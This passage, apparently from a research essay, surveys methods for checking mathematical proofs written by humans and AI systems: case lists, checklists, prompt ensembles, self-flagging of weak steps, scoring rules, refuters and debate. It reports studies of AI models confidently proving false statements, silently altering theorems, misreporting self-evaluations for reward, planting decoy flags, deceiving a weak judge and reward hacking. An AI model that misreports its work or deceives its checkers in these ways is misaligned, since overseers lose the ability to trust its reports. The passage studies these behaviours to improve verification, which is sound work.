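The arguments for both cases are sound, but the coverage claim is false because {1, −2} satisfies the assumptions and belongs to neither case. In the original proof, this mistake was one routine-looking step among three. In the case list, coverage is a separate claim, so a checker knows that the whole proof depends on it.

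The author could add a third case for sets with both positive and negative elements. The coverage claim would then be true, because every non-zero integer is positive or negative. But the author would have to prove the inequality for mixed sets, and {1, −2} is a counterexample to that too. A case list can't make a false theorem true, but it reduces the number of places in the proof where the error could be hidden.

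Yang and colleagues give a real example of an empty coverage claim. An AI system was asked to find every polynomial that turns repunits (1, 11, 111, ...) into repunits. It gave the correct family, then ruled out all other polynomials by remarking that the condition must hold for infinitely many repunits, which does not prove that no others work. A valid proof can change variables so that the polynomial sends powers of 10 to powers of 10, then compare its values with its leading term to show that only one form is possible. A checker who tested only the listed polynomials would have missed this gap.

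Coverage is easiest to check when the author divides the problem by yes-or-no questions. "S has a negative element" and "S has no negative element" cover every possibility by logic alone, and the author can divide each half again in the same way. But ten independent questions produce 1,024 cases.

There is some evidence that AI authors would also find this easier than writing a list from scratch. Chen and colleagues asked small models to pick out all the words in a list that fit a rule. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed the words, but at least 0.97 when they wrote a short program to select them. Part of the difficulty came from answering in one go, since GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason first. However, these were word lists and the question stated the rule, whereas the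 author of a proof has to find the right way to divide the problem.

An author also has to notice that there are cases to list. One incomplete proof that Kong and colleagues describe uses limits at two points without ensuring that a distribution function is continuous there. Such a proof doesn't look like a case analysis, so a rule about listing cases might not prompt the author to consider the points where continuity fails.

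### Objections to cases that are not missing

Checkers looking for missing cases sometimes report cases the proof does not need. GPT-5.1 did this with more than half of the complete word lists. The judge in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* that wrongly required an argument about cubes made the same mistake with proofs of two propositions from Euclid's *Elements*.

The propositions, 9.9 and 9.10, concern sequences such as 1, a, a², a³, and the versions in the experiment were only about squares. The judge's instructions were careful. Each required case needed either its own argument or a general argument that covered it, and the judge had to write a convincing record of any defect before reporting an error. But it measured completeness against Thomas Heath's longer proof, not against the statement. (Heath's translation, as usually printed, states both propositions for cubes as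 well, so the objection would have been fair against the fuller text.)

One way to prevent such objections is to require the checker to name something that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but fits none of the listed cases. In the running example, {1, −2} qualifies, but a set containing zero does not, because the assumptions exclude it. The judge could not have named a cube, because the statement it was checking made no claim about cubes. If the checker has no example but finds the coverage argument unconvincing, as with the repunits, it should object that the author has not proved coverage.

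### What checklists do for human reviewers

Software engineers have tested checklists more thoroughly than mathematicians have, and the results are mostly disappointing. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code with two planted security flaws. One flaw was writing passwords to an error log, and the other was scrambling passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
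|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for made a large difference. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even though both checklists had items that pointed to the planted flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. It also covered only two flaws, both well known. More than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment never finished it.

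*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found that reviewers with a checklist did not differ significantly from those without one in defects found, effort or false alarms. It also cites two earlier experiments on software requirements, by Porter and Votta and by Lanubile and Visaggio, in which checklists did not help reviewers find more defects.

The best type of checklist may depend on the difficulty of the task. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared unaided code review with an ordinary checklist and with a guided one that specified what to check, where and when. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the study had 70 participants, and the guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code. On complex code, reviewers did better with the ordinary checklist, which let them decide how to proceed.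 Checking a research proof is probably more like reviewing complex code, so a rigid sequence of checks could hinder an expert.

A detailed checklist also leaves room for disagreement. An olympiad marking scheme is in effect a checklist for a single problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently marked 48 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7. The solutions were made by planting errors in correct ones. The experts' marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one mark for 85%.

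### Twelve prompts instead of one checklist

An AI checker can easily read a proof many times and look for something different each time. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026). They had noticed that the model often repeated an author's bad reasoning and approved it, or invented a missing justification and passed the proof as if the author had supplied it.

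They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would overcome these habits on 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, including:

- a gap finder, which looks for phrases such as "one can verify" and for inductions that the author mentions but does not carry out;
- a false-lemma check, which tries to disprove each stated lemma with a simple counterexample;
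- a proof repair prompt, under which the model tries to fix the proof and rejects it if it needs fixing.

The repair prompt uses the model's tendency to fill gaps. In one example, the model supplied a missing justification and accepted the proof under the ordinary prompt, but identified the case analysis as incomplete under the repair prompt.

At least one prompt led the model to the annotated error in 137 of the 140 proofs. The paper's introduction lists five missed errors, but the section describing the experiment lists three, which is the figure to use. No single prompt found nearly as many errors as the prompts did together. The strictest, which told the model to assume that a proof was wrong until convinced otherwise, found 108.

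The figure of 137 is still too favorable, because Claude Code kept revising the prompts against these same proofs. Some of the revised prompts read like notes on particular mistakes. For example, the false-lemma prompt warns about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had annotated the errors, and Naik and colleagues inspected only 15 of its annotations. With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B also flagged errors in 137 proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B flagged them in only 90. For both models, about 15% of the reported errors did not match the annotated ones.

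The prompts also led the model to reject many correct proofs, up to 37.3% when a single prompt was used alone. A rule that rejected a proof whenever any prompt produced an objection would reject at least as many correct proofs as the worst single prompt.

Naik and colleagues therefore searched again, this time for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls to the model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised one. A proof passes if at least eight calls approve it.

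This rule rejects a proof only when at least five of the twelve calls vote against it. If one specialised call finds a missing case and the other eleven find no error, the proof passes by 11 votes to 1. The ensemble therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses some of the rare errors that the specialised prompts can catch. On a collection of 1,000 olympiad proofs, including the ones used to develop the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. Without the ensemble, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort accepted 5% of flawed proofs.

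The benefit seems to come from separate readings with different aims. When Naik and colleagues merged all 12 prompts into one long prompt, it did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also worked less well than the ensemble. The merged prompt resembles the checklists in the software experiments, where adding items to a general instruction did little. None of those experiments tested a separate reading for each item.

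One of the ordinary prompts that Naik and colleagues tested required a strict step-by-step evaluation. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. For GPT-5.2, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suspect that models reading step by step miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. In a proof by cases, for example, a model might flag Case 1 for ignoring negative numbers, although Case 2 covers them.

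### Filling in the list without doing the work

An author can game a case list by ending it with "Case 3: otherwise. The argument is similar." The word "otherwise" guarantees that the list covers every case, but the argument for the remaining cases may not be similar. A checker can ask the author to name the change that turns one case into the other. For example, replacing every element of S by its negative turns an all-negative set into an all-positive one without affecting either side of the inequality, but no such change turns {1, −2} into an all-positive set. The same test works for "without loss of generality", which authors use when they prove one case and claim that the rest follow by symmetry.

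When cases overlap, an incomplete list can look more than complete. Suppose an author claims that every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by 2, divisible by 3, or prime. Some numbers fit two of these descriptions, and every number from 2 to 24 fits at least one. The first number that fits none is 25, so a reviewer trying small examples, a method that a later section covers, would have to go that far to find the gap. It is quicker to negate all three conditions and look for a number that is not divisible by 2, not divisible by 3, and not prime, such as 5 × 5.

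Authors and AI checkers can also answer a checklist by rote, much as the models trained on lists of criteria learned to claim that they had met them. Yang and colleagues used AI to label proofs, with a prompt that required a true-or-false verdict on each of four conditions, including structural completeness. They kept a proof only if five AI judgements agreed on its overall correctness, then had people audit samples from 30 batches. They discarded 12 of the batches because the human and AI verdicts agreed too rarely.

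Requiring quotations helped expose the empty claims of the models trained on criteria, and it can also help with coverage. The author must quote the sentence that proves coverage, and the checker must explain why that sentence is true. In the original three-line proof, the only sentence the author could quote is "So all elements of S have the same sign", which is the false step.

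## Asking the author to flag its weakest steps

Even with a good checklist, a reviewer has to decide which steps of a long proof to read most closely. The author may be able to help, because they may remember which steps they calculated and which they only felt had to be true. Several proposals therefore ask authors, and AI systems in particular, to flag the steps they consider doubtful or unproved.

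### Marks, rankings and probabilities

Some kinds of flag carry more information than others. Here is what an honest but unsure author might write about the three-line proof that |sum of S| ≥ |S|:

| Kind of flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Mark on each unproved step | "Step 2 is unproved." |
| Ranking of steps by doubt | 2, then 3, then 1 |
| Probability that each step is sound | Step 1: 99%. Step 2: 60%. Step 3: 95%. |
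| One confidence score for the whole proof | 56% |

The simplest flag is a mark on each doubtful step, but the author has to decide how much doubt deserves one. Ranking the steps from weakest to strongest avoids that decision, but some step ranks as weakest even when every step is sound. Giving each step a probability of being sound lets the checker compare steps from different proofs. If each probability assumes that all earlier steps are sound, their product is the chance that the whole proof is sound. A three-step proof with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95 scores about 0.56, and a 20-step proof with 98% for each step has only a 67% chance of being sound. This score can help a checker choose which of several proofs to read first, but it doesn't show which step is weakest.

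The argument for flags has two premises: checking time is scarce, and the author knows something about where the flaw might be. Time is scarce for human experts, who may need days to check a proof that an AI system wrote in minutes. This is less of a constraint for AI checkers, and if a module-by-module check of an olympiad proof costs about 17 cents, as it did for Barkallah and colleagues, there is little reason to skip the unflagged steps. The second premise is much less certain.

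### Confident proofs of false theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked AI models to prove false statements. Any such proof must contain a flaw, so a model that can detect where it guessed would have a step to flag.

The problems came from competitions set in 2025. A language model changed each one into a false but plausible statement, and an olympiad medallist edited the results and discarded the bad ones, leaving 504. One original problem asks for every function f that satisfies f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards. The only solution is the zero function, but the altered version asks for a proof that a non-zero solution also exists.

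GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" the false statement it was given 29.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. On the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 38.9%. Its rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. Eight of the ten models were clearly more likely to "prove" the false statement when they could not solve the original problem. This is a concern for flagging, because a checker most needs flags when the problem is too hard for the author.

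Newer models vary widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test with 87 false statements, made by altering results from recent research papers. A model passed if it recognized that the statement was false or said it could not prove it.

| Model | Passed on false research statements | Score on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
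| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at writing olympiad proofs but only about half as likely to resist a false statement. Skill at writing proofs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will admit it has no proof. All four models now have successors, and the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests these figures can change quickly.

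These tests are harsher than ordinary flagging in one respect: a request to prove a statement implies that it is true, so a model may attempt a proof even when it would otherwise question the statement. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check the statement first, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points. But the improvement came mainly from responses that corrected the theorem and proved the true version without disclosing the change. That is better than a false proof, but a reader who trusts the heading would still think the false theorem had been proved.

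Sometimes a proof already contains the information its author would need to flag a problem honestly. *QEDBENCH* (2026) records an expert's comments on an algebra proof by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which had been given a false statement. The model did all the work needed to show that the statement was wrong but still concluded that it was correct.

### Confidence scores

Petrov and colleagues also asked five models to give a numerical confidence with each response, and tested whether the number could separate false proofs from good responses. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best models reached about 0.75, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 0.5. At 0.75, a threshold strict enough to remove most of the false proofs would also remove many good responses.

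DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini tended to report lower confidence when they had "proved" something false, but two Qwen models reported higher confidence, so the score could mislead a checker who didn't know which kind of model had written the proof. Petrov and colleagues had the Qwen models write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest or lowest confidence. Only one of the four combinations of model and selection rule made a noticeable difference, cutting the larger model's rate of false proofs by 6.4 percentage points. For the smaller model, measures based on the probabilities it assigned to each word were even less informative than its stated confidence.

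Overconfidence also appears when the statement is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, introduce ProofGrid, a set of logic tasks that a program can mark. In one task, they removed a run of steps from each of 200 proofs about equations and asked models to fill the gap and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They tested whether the ratings were calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Many models were badly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident, so accepting only high-confidence answers did not reliably filter out wrong ones.

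An earlier version of the task allowed any confidence from 0 to 1, but the models used only a few values, such as 0.8 and 0.95. Per-step probabilities from such a model would be much less precise than they look.

### Errors an author rejects when it sees them alone

ProofGrid also provides the best evidence that authors could flag their own mistakes. In another task, models wrote proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic. Each step listed the premises it used, so a program could check it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave each model individual steps from its own proofs and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The models often rejected steps they had written.

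The results appear as a stability index. If x is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects in isolation, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6.

An index of 1 means the model never contradicted its own proofs. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.62, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.27. The paper interprets 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that a proof contradicts the model's own judgement, but the index is not a probability. Solving the formula for x gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and about 54% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

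The rate for incorrect proofs alone is more useful for flagging. On those proofs, the index was 0.38 for GPT-5.2 and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1, which means the models could recognize their own errors in about 41% and 73% of them, respectively, but did not do so while writing. Asking a model to reread each step separately after finishing the proof might produce better flags than asking it to add them along the way.

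These proofs have tiny steps that list their premises, so the findings may not carry over to research papers, where a step may depend on conventions from ten pages earlier. Also, a model that rereads its steps one by one is acting as a checker, and a different model could do that job just as well. The author's flags have an advantage only if the author has information about how it wrote the proof that other readers can't work out from the text.

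### Errors the author does not notice

Koren (2026) states in *Theorist Toolbox* that a model cannot flag an error it does not detect. In the running example, an author who has confused "no opposite pair" with "no opposite signs" will think step 2 is obvious. That author will probably flag step 3, if anything, because it involves some arithmetic.

Koren, an economist, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design an incentive scheme for a model of university grading in three different ways. In the first, the model wrote a single long proof. Its instructions banned phrases such as "clearly" and required it to separate proved claims from conjectures. It reported some real limitations, such as that it had not shown that the scheme's payments would balance. The result was the most polished of the three but the least verified, because nobody had tested it numerically or given it a second reading.

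In another run, a team of AI agents worked under a "strict mode" that required them to mark every gap, and the marks were collected in an appendix. This output looked the least finished, but a reader could see what was still unproved. The agents still left a false claim unmarked. A reviewing agent found a counterexample to it, and the team had to weaken the claim to a conditional statement. In the remaining run, a second model, instructed to refute the first, overturned three claims that Koren had believed. One person ran this trial on one problem, so it shows that authors can miss their own errors under strict flagging rules but not how often they do.

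Errors that authors don't notice may also leave few traces in the wording. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's search for phrases such as "well-known" missed four flawed proofs. In all four, the unproved claim was implicit. The AI system had applied a named theorem in the wrong setting or carried out a formal manipulation without comment. They estimate that a second pass checking each use of a named theorem against the theorem's conditions would have caught three of the four.

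### What flags can gain and lose

A small model illustrates how much flagging depends on the author's knowledge and honesty. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one of them flawed, and the author must flag four. The checker has time to read four steps closely and has an 80% chance of spotting the flaw if it is among them. An honest author's flags include the flawed step 70% of the time. A dishonest author knows where the flaw is and flags four sound steps as decoys.

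| Steps the checker reads | Flaw found, honest flags | Flaw found, decoy flags |
|---|---|---|
| Four at random | 16% | 16% |
| The four flagged steps | 56% | 0% |
| Two flagged steps and two random unflagged ones | 31% | 10% |

The first row is 4/20 × 0.8, and the 56% is 0.7 × 0.8. In the last row, an honest author's flaw is among the flagged steps 70% of the time, and the checker reads half of those. Otherwise it is one of 16 unflagged steps, of which the checker reads two:

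0.7 × 2/4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2/16 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.03 = 31%.

With decoys, only the unflagged steps matter, and the chance is 2/16 × 0.8 = 10%.

Reading honestly flagged steps beats reading random ones whenever the flags include the flaw more than 20% of the time. The assumed 70% is close to the 73% of incorrect proofs in which Gemini 3.1 rejected one of its own steps. At GPT-5.2's rate of 41%, the checker would have a 33% chance of finding the flaw, about twice the chance from random reading. Both comparisons are generous, because the ProofGrid models judged each step separately and weren't limited to four flags.

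For a single proof, splitting the reading between flagged and unflagged steps does worse than following the flags if they are honest, and worse than ignoring them if they are decoys. Splitting is mainly useful over many proofs by the same author. A checker who reads only flagged steps can't tell an author who plants decoys from an excellent one, because the flagged steps turn out to be sound in both cases. Reading two unflagged steps in each of 100 flawed proofs would find about 3 flaws if the flags were honest and about 10 if they were decoys.

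### Scoring rules and audits

If the author states the probability that each step is sound, a reward can depend on how accurate those probabilities are. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Here the outcome is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it is not, and a lower score means the probabilities were more accurate.

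Suppose an author believes that a step has probability q of being sound but reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The author can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so reporting honestly minimizes the expected penalty. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the author thinks a step is 60% likely to be sound, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while claiming to be certain that it is sound gives 0.40.

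Squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, an author who thought a step was 60% likely to be right would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for reporting that honestly, but 0.40 for claiming certainty. This rule would reward authors for exaggerating their confidence whenever they think a step is more likely right than wrong.

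A proper scoring rule rewards the author for reporting its confidence honestly, but it can't tell the author which steps are weak. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines in the ProofGrid logic proofs. If it had written "99%" beside every line, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.01 (zero is ideal), but the checker would have learned nothing about which lines to read. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) makes a similar point formally by splitting a model's squared error into two parts, one from misjudging the average success rate on each problem and one from failing to adjust as the available evidence changes. A constant confidence doesn't reduce the second part, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

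The rule also requires an auditor to check whether steps are sound, but the auditor doesn't have to check them all. Checking one step in five at random and multiplying the penalties by five would leave the expected penalty unchanged. The choice of steps must not depend on the author's probabilities. If the auditor checked only steps with low probabilities, an author could protect a false step by marking it 100%.

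If the audit misses flaws, the rule rewards authors for predicting the auditor's verdict instead of reporting how likely a step is to be sound. Suppose an author thinks a step is only 30% likely to be sound, but the auditor accepts every sound step and 80% of flawed ones. The auditor will then accept the step with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, so the author minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 86%. The audit therefore has to be better than the ordinary check, for instance because it comes later, when experts have had more time or a formal proof is available.

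Even with perfect audits, the author may care about more than the score. In the 60% example, reporting 60% honestly reduces the penalty by 0.16. If that report makes the checker look closely and reject the proof, and the author values acceptance at more than 0.16, the author will do better by claiming certainty.

### Training models to report their own gaps

The training of DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how this conflict can arise. Shao and colleagues asked the model to follow each proof with a self-evaluation that discusses its key or doubtful steps and gives the proof a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. A separate verifier's mark for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% was for the self-evaluation, and depended on how close the model's mark was to the verifier's and whether the issues it described were real.

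This encourages a model to admit flaws that the verifier can detect. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that also gives it 0 can still earn 0.24, while one that claims full marks earns nothing. The incentive reverses if the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1. Claiming full marks can then earn the whole reward, while giving the proof 0 earns at most 0.76. The penalty is the difference between the model's mark and the verifier's, rather than its square, so a model that estimates a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of none does best by claiming full marks, if its self-evaluation would be equally convincing whichever mark it claimed.

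Self-evaluation still worked fairly well. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each problem from a 2024 olympiad shortlist and picked the proof the model itself had rated highest. The verifier the model had trained against scored these proofs considerably higher than the average attempt. They also report that when the model did not fully solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real issues in its proof.

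OpenAI has tried to remove the conflict by separating the two rewards. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. It is rewarded only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

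They expect models to confess because honesty is usually the easier way to earn this reward. A judge can easily confirm a fault that the model points out, even one the judge would struggle to find in a long answer. So even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, the model does better by being honest as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This reasoning applies well to proofs, where finding a flaw may take hours but confirming that {1, −2} contradicts step 2 takes only seconds.

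In one test, Barak and colleagues used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. But confessions about such answers became nearly 100% accurate. Counting words is much simpler than judging a proof, but this is good evidence that a model can learn to deceive a judge in its answer and still report the deception.

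Confessions worked less well when the model had made an honest mistake than when it had broken the rules deliberately. This is a serious limitation for proofs, since many flaws are honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions it is asked without mentioning other problems. They have not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's, so it is unclear whether an author can flag weak steps in its own proof better than an ordinary checker could.

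*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training models to admit simple mistakes also made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. This works only if the model can put its hidden objective into words, which is much the same limit as Koren's.

### Decoys, blanket flags and harmless admissions

An author can easily flag a sound step as a decoy. In the three-line proof, an author could flag "each of these is at least 1" in step 3 and add that it relies on the elements being non-zero integers. The checker confirms this in a few seconds and may think better of the author, while step 2 gets no attention. Checking unflagged steps at random makes this tactic riskier, especially if the author is penalized more for an unflagged flaw than for a flagged one.

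An author can also flag everything. If all 20 steps in the earlier model are flagged, the checker is back to reading four at random and finds the flaw 16% of the time, yet the author can still say it flagged the flaw. Limiting the number of flags prevents this, as does requiring a ranking without ties. But a strict limit can keep an honest author from flagging every step it doubts.

Explanations attached to flags can also do harm. Shao and colleagues prompt the model to explain why it first doubted a correct step and why the step is right after all. An honest explanation could save the checker time, but a dishonest author could use one to argue for a false step, and admitting an earlier doubt would make the argument sound more careful. To guard against this, the checker can judge the step before reading the explanation.

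Admissions can also lead reviewers to trust a proof more than they should. An author can safely remark that some constant is probably not the best possible, because the theorem doesn't depend on the constant being optimal. Even admitting a fatal gap can help a proof pass. Dang and colleagues' grader sometimes accepted an incomplete solution that opened by admitting the gap, but never accepted the same solution without the admission.

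One remedy is to separate the reward for reporting a gap from the verdict on the proof. The author can earn credit for the report, as in OpenAI's confessions, but the theorem remains unproved until someone fills the gap. Koren's reviewing agent had three possible verdicts, including "approve with flags", and a reader who sees only the word "approve" could miss the flags.

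## Adversarial checking

Flags help only if the author knows which steps are weak and is willing to point them out. A refuter is a human or AI checker instructed to find flaws in the derivation instead of grading it, and it can work without flags.

A checker asked to grade a proof can stop once the proof seems good enough, but one asked to refute it has achieved nothing until it finds a flaw. The refuter must name a false step and say why it is false, give a counterexample, or say exactly which argument is missing. An objection like "Step 2 is unconvincing" is not enough. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a system with this rule. When its AI verifier rejects a proof, it must give the position of the flaw and evidence for it, and the prover receives both before trying again.

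The author can then reply to each objection, and a judge decides who is right. The judge may be a person or another AI system.

### One round on the running example

A refuter might raise two objections to the three-line proof that |sum of S| ≥ |S|:

| Objection | Author's reply | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 never shows that each absolute value is at least 1. | The elements are non-zero integers. | Dismissed |
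| Step 2 says that all elements have the same sign. This is false for {5, −2}, which has no opposite pair. | The sum of {5, −2} is 3 and the set has two elements, so the claim holds. | Upheld |

Both replies are true, but the second defends the claim instead of answering the objection to step 2. The proof therefore fails, although nobody has yet shown that the claim is false. The refuter could show this by offering {1, −2} as a counterexample.

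A hurried judge might dismiss the objection because the arithmetic in the second reply is right. The judge has to check whether each reply answers the objection the refuter actually made. The main reason to expect refuters to help is that a flaw is usually much easier to confirm than to find, so the judge doesn't have to follow the rest of the proof.

### A single pass, a pair and a team

Koren's experiment with university grading compared three ways of checking work by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

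| Arrangement | Who checked | What the check caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The model itself, under strict writing rules | Some limits of its own results |
| Proposer and refuter | OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, with instructions to break each claim; Koren, who reviewed its objections; simulations | Three false or overstated claims |
| Team with a reviewer gate | A reviewing agent that could reject any part of the work | One overstated claim, one wrong formula and one whole sub-project |

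The refuter overturned three claims, all of which had looked plausible. The first was that a method of adjusting grades for course difficulty removes any advantage of choosing an easy course, no matter how the other students perform. A small counterexample showed that this is true only on average.

The second claim was that the payments to instructors would balance, so the scheme would need no outside money. Each instructor's payment was a known term plus a term that depended only on the other instructors' grades. If the payments added up to zero, the sum of the known terms would have to equal a sum of functions, each of which does not depend on one of the instructors' grades. Differentiating such a sum once with respect to every instructor's grades gives zero. The refuter calculated the same derivative for the sum of the known terms and found that it is never zero, so the payments cannot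 balance.

The third was that the adjustment had to leave out a student's own data to be neutral on average, but the standard version turned out to be neutral already.

In the team's run, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. The scheme's score did not depend on what the grader privately knew, so a grader who always reported the expected value scored higher than an honest one (−1.130 versus −1.348 in one worked example).

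The single pass produced the most polished and least verified document, so a reader could not judge from the polish whether anyone had checked the mathematics. Its error count can't be compared with the others because nobody was assigned to look for errors in it. It did avoid one mistake that the proposer in the pair made, because it declined to claim that its payments would balance.

One person ran this comparison on one problem. The checking was not the only thing that varied, because the runs also produced different kinds of scheme, for students or instructors and with or without money. Koren decided which objections were real, and describes each objection as "a lead, not a verdict" because the refuter also produced many false alarms. It treated standard conventions as errors and demanded generality that the result did not need. Koren did not count the false alarms, so the experiment shows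 that a refuter can catch serious errors, but not how many false alarms a reader must sort through to find each one.

### A model checking its own work

Koren's refuter came from a different company than the proposer. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests why that might matter. It describes an open-source system, also called QED, in which AI agents write and check proofs for research problems. In early trials, a model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to approve its own reasoning. Using separate calls removed the shared context but only partly solved the problem, because the checker still often missed subtle flaws in proofs by the same model. An and colleagues attribute these misses to shared reasoning habits.

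QED's verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof. One stage compares the statement with the original problem and checks the citations and structure, and another checks the individual steps. Users can also have models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write and check proofs in parallel, so that errors that one model tends to miss are less likely to affect the outcome.

An and colleagues describe the bias from experience and give no figures for it, and their best result came from a single model. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and, as verifier, accepted 17, all of which experts confirmed. So a model can check its own proofs well if the checking is sufficiently separate and organized, although 17 is a small number. A verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The result also doesn't show how many of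 the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

### Rejecting on any objection

An easier way to find more flaws is to run the same refuter several times and reject the proof if any run produces an objection. Suppose a refuter objects to 60% of flawed proofs and 10% of sound ones. If the runs are independent, k runs reject a flawed proof with probability 1 − 0.4ᵏ and a sound one with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

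| Runs | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Share of rejected proofs that are flawed, if half of all proofs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 57% | 64% |

Four runs of the adversarial check catch nearly every flawed proof but reject a third of the sound ones. If one proof in ten is flawed, about three quarters of the rejected proofs are sound.

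Real runs are not independent, so extra runs find fewer flaws than the table predicts. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of detection per run, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but four runs now find

½(1 − 0.1⁴) + ½(1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 88%.

If the refuter always finds the same 60% of flaws, running it again gains nothing. Ordinary reading in Barkallah and colleagues' First Proof test looks closer to this case. If readings missed flaws independently, a second one would have raised recall from 54% to 79%, but extra readings barely changed it.

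False alarms can also be correlated across runs, in which case extra runs reject fewer additional sound proofs. If the refuter misunderstands the same convention on every run, it rejects the same sound proofs each time. But a refuter that invents a different complaint on each run will eventually reject almost every proof.

A second reader who confirms each objection can prevent much of this damage. Suppose this reader upholds 95% of real objections and 20% of false ones. A single run then produces a confirmed objection to 57% of flawed proofs and 2% of sound ones. Four independent runs together reject about 97% of flawed proofs, almost the same as without the second reader, but only 8% of sound ones, down from 34%. These figures assume that objections are much easier to judge than proofs, which is reasonable for a counterexample such as {5, −2} but less so for a complaint that an argument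 is incomplete.

### Debate in front of a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. When the debate is about a proof, the proof's author defends the derivation and a refuter attacks it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant training experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the solution's author was rewarded with the fraction of "correct" votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution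 and was rewarded with the fraction of "incorrect" votes.

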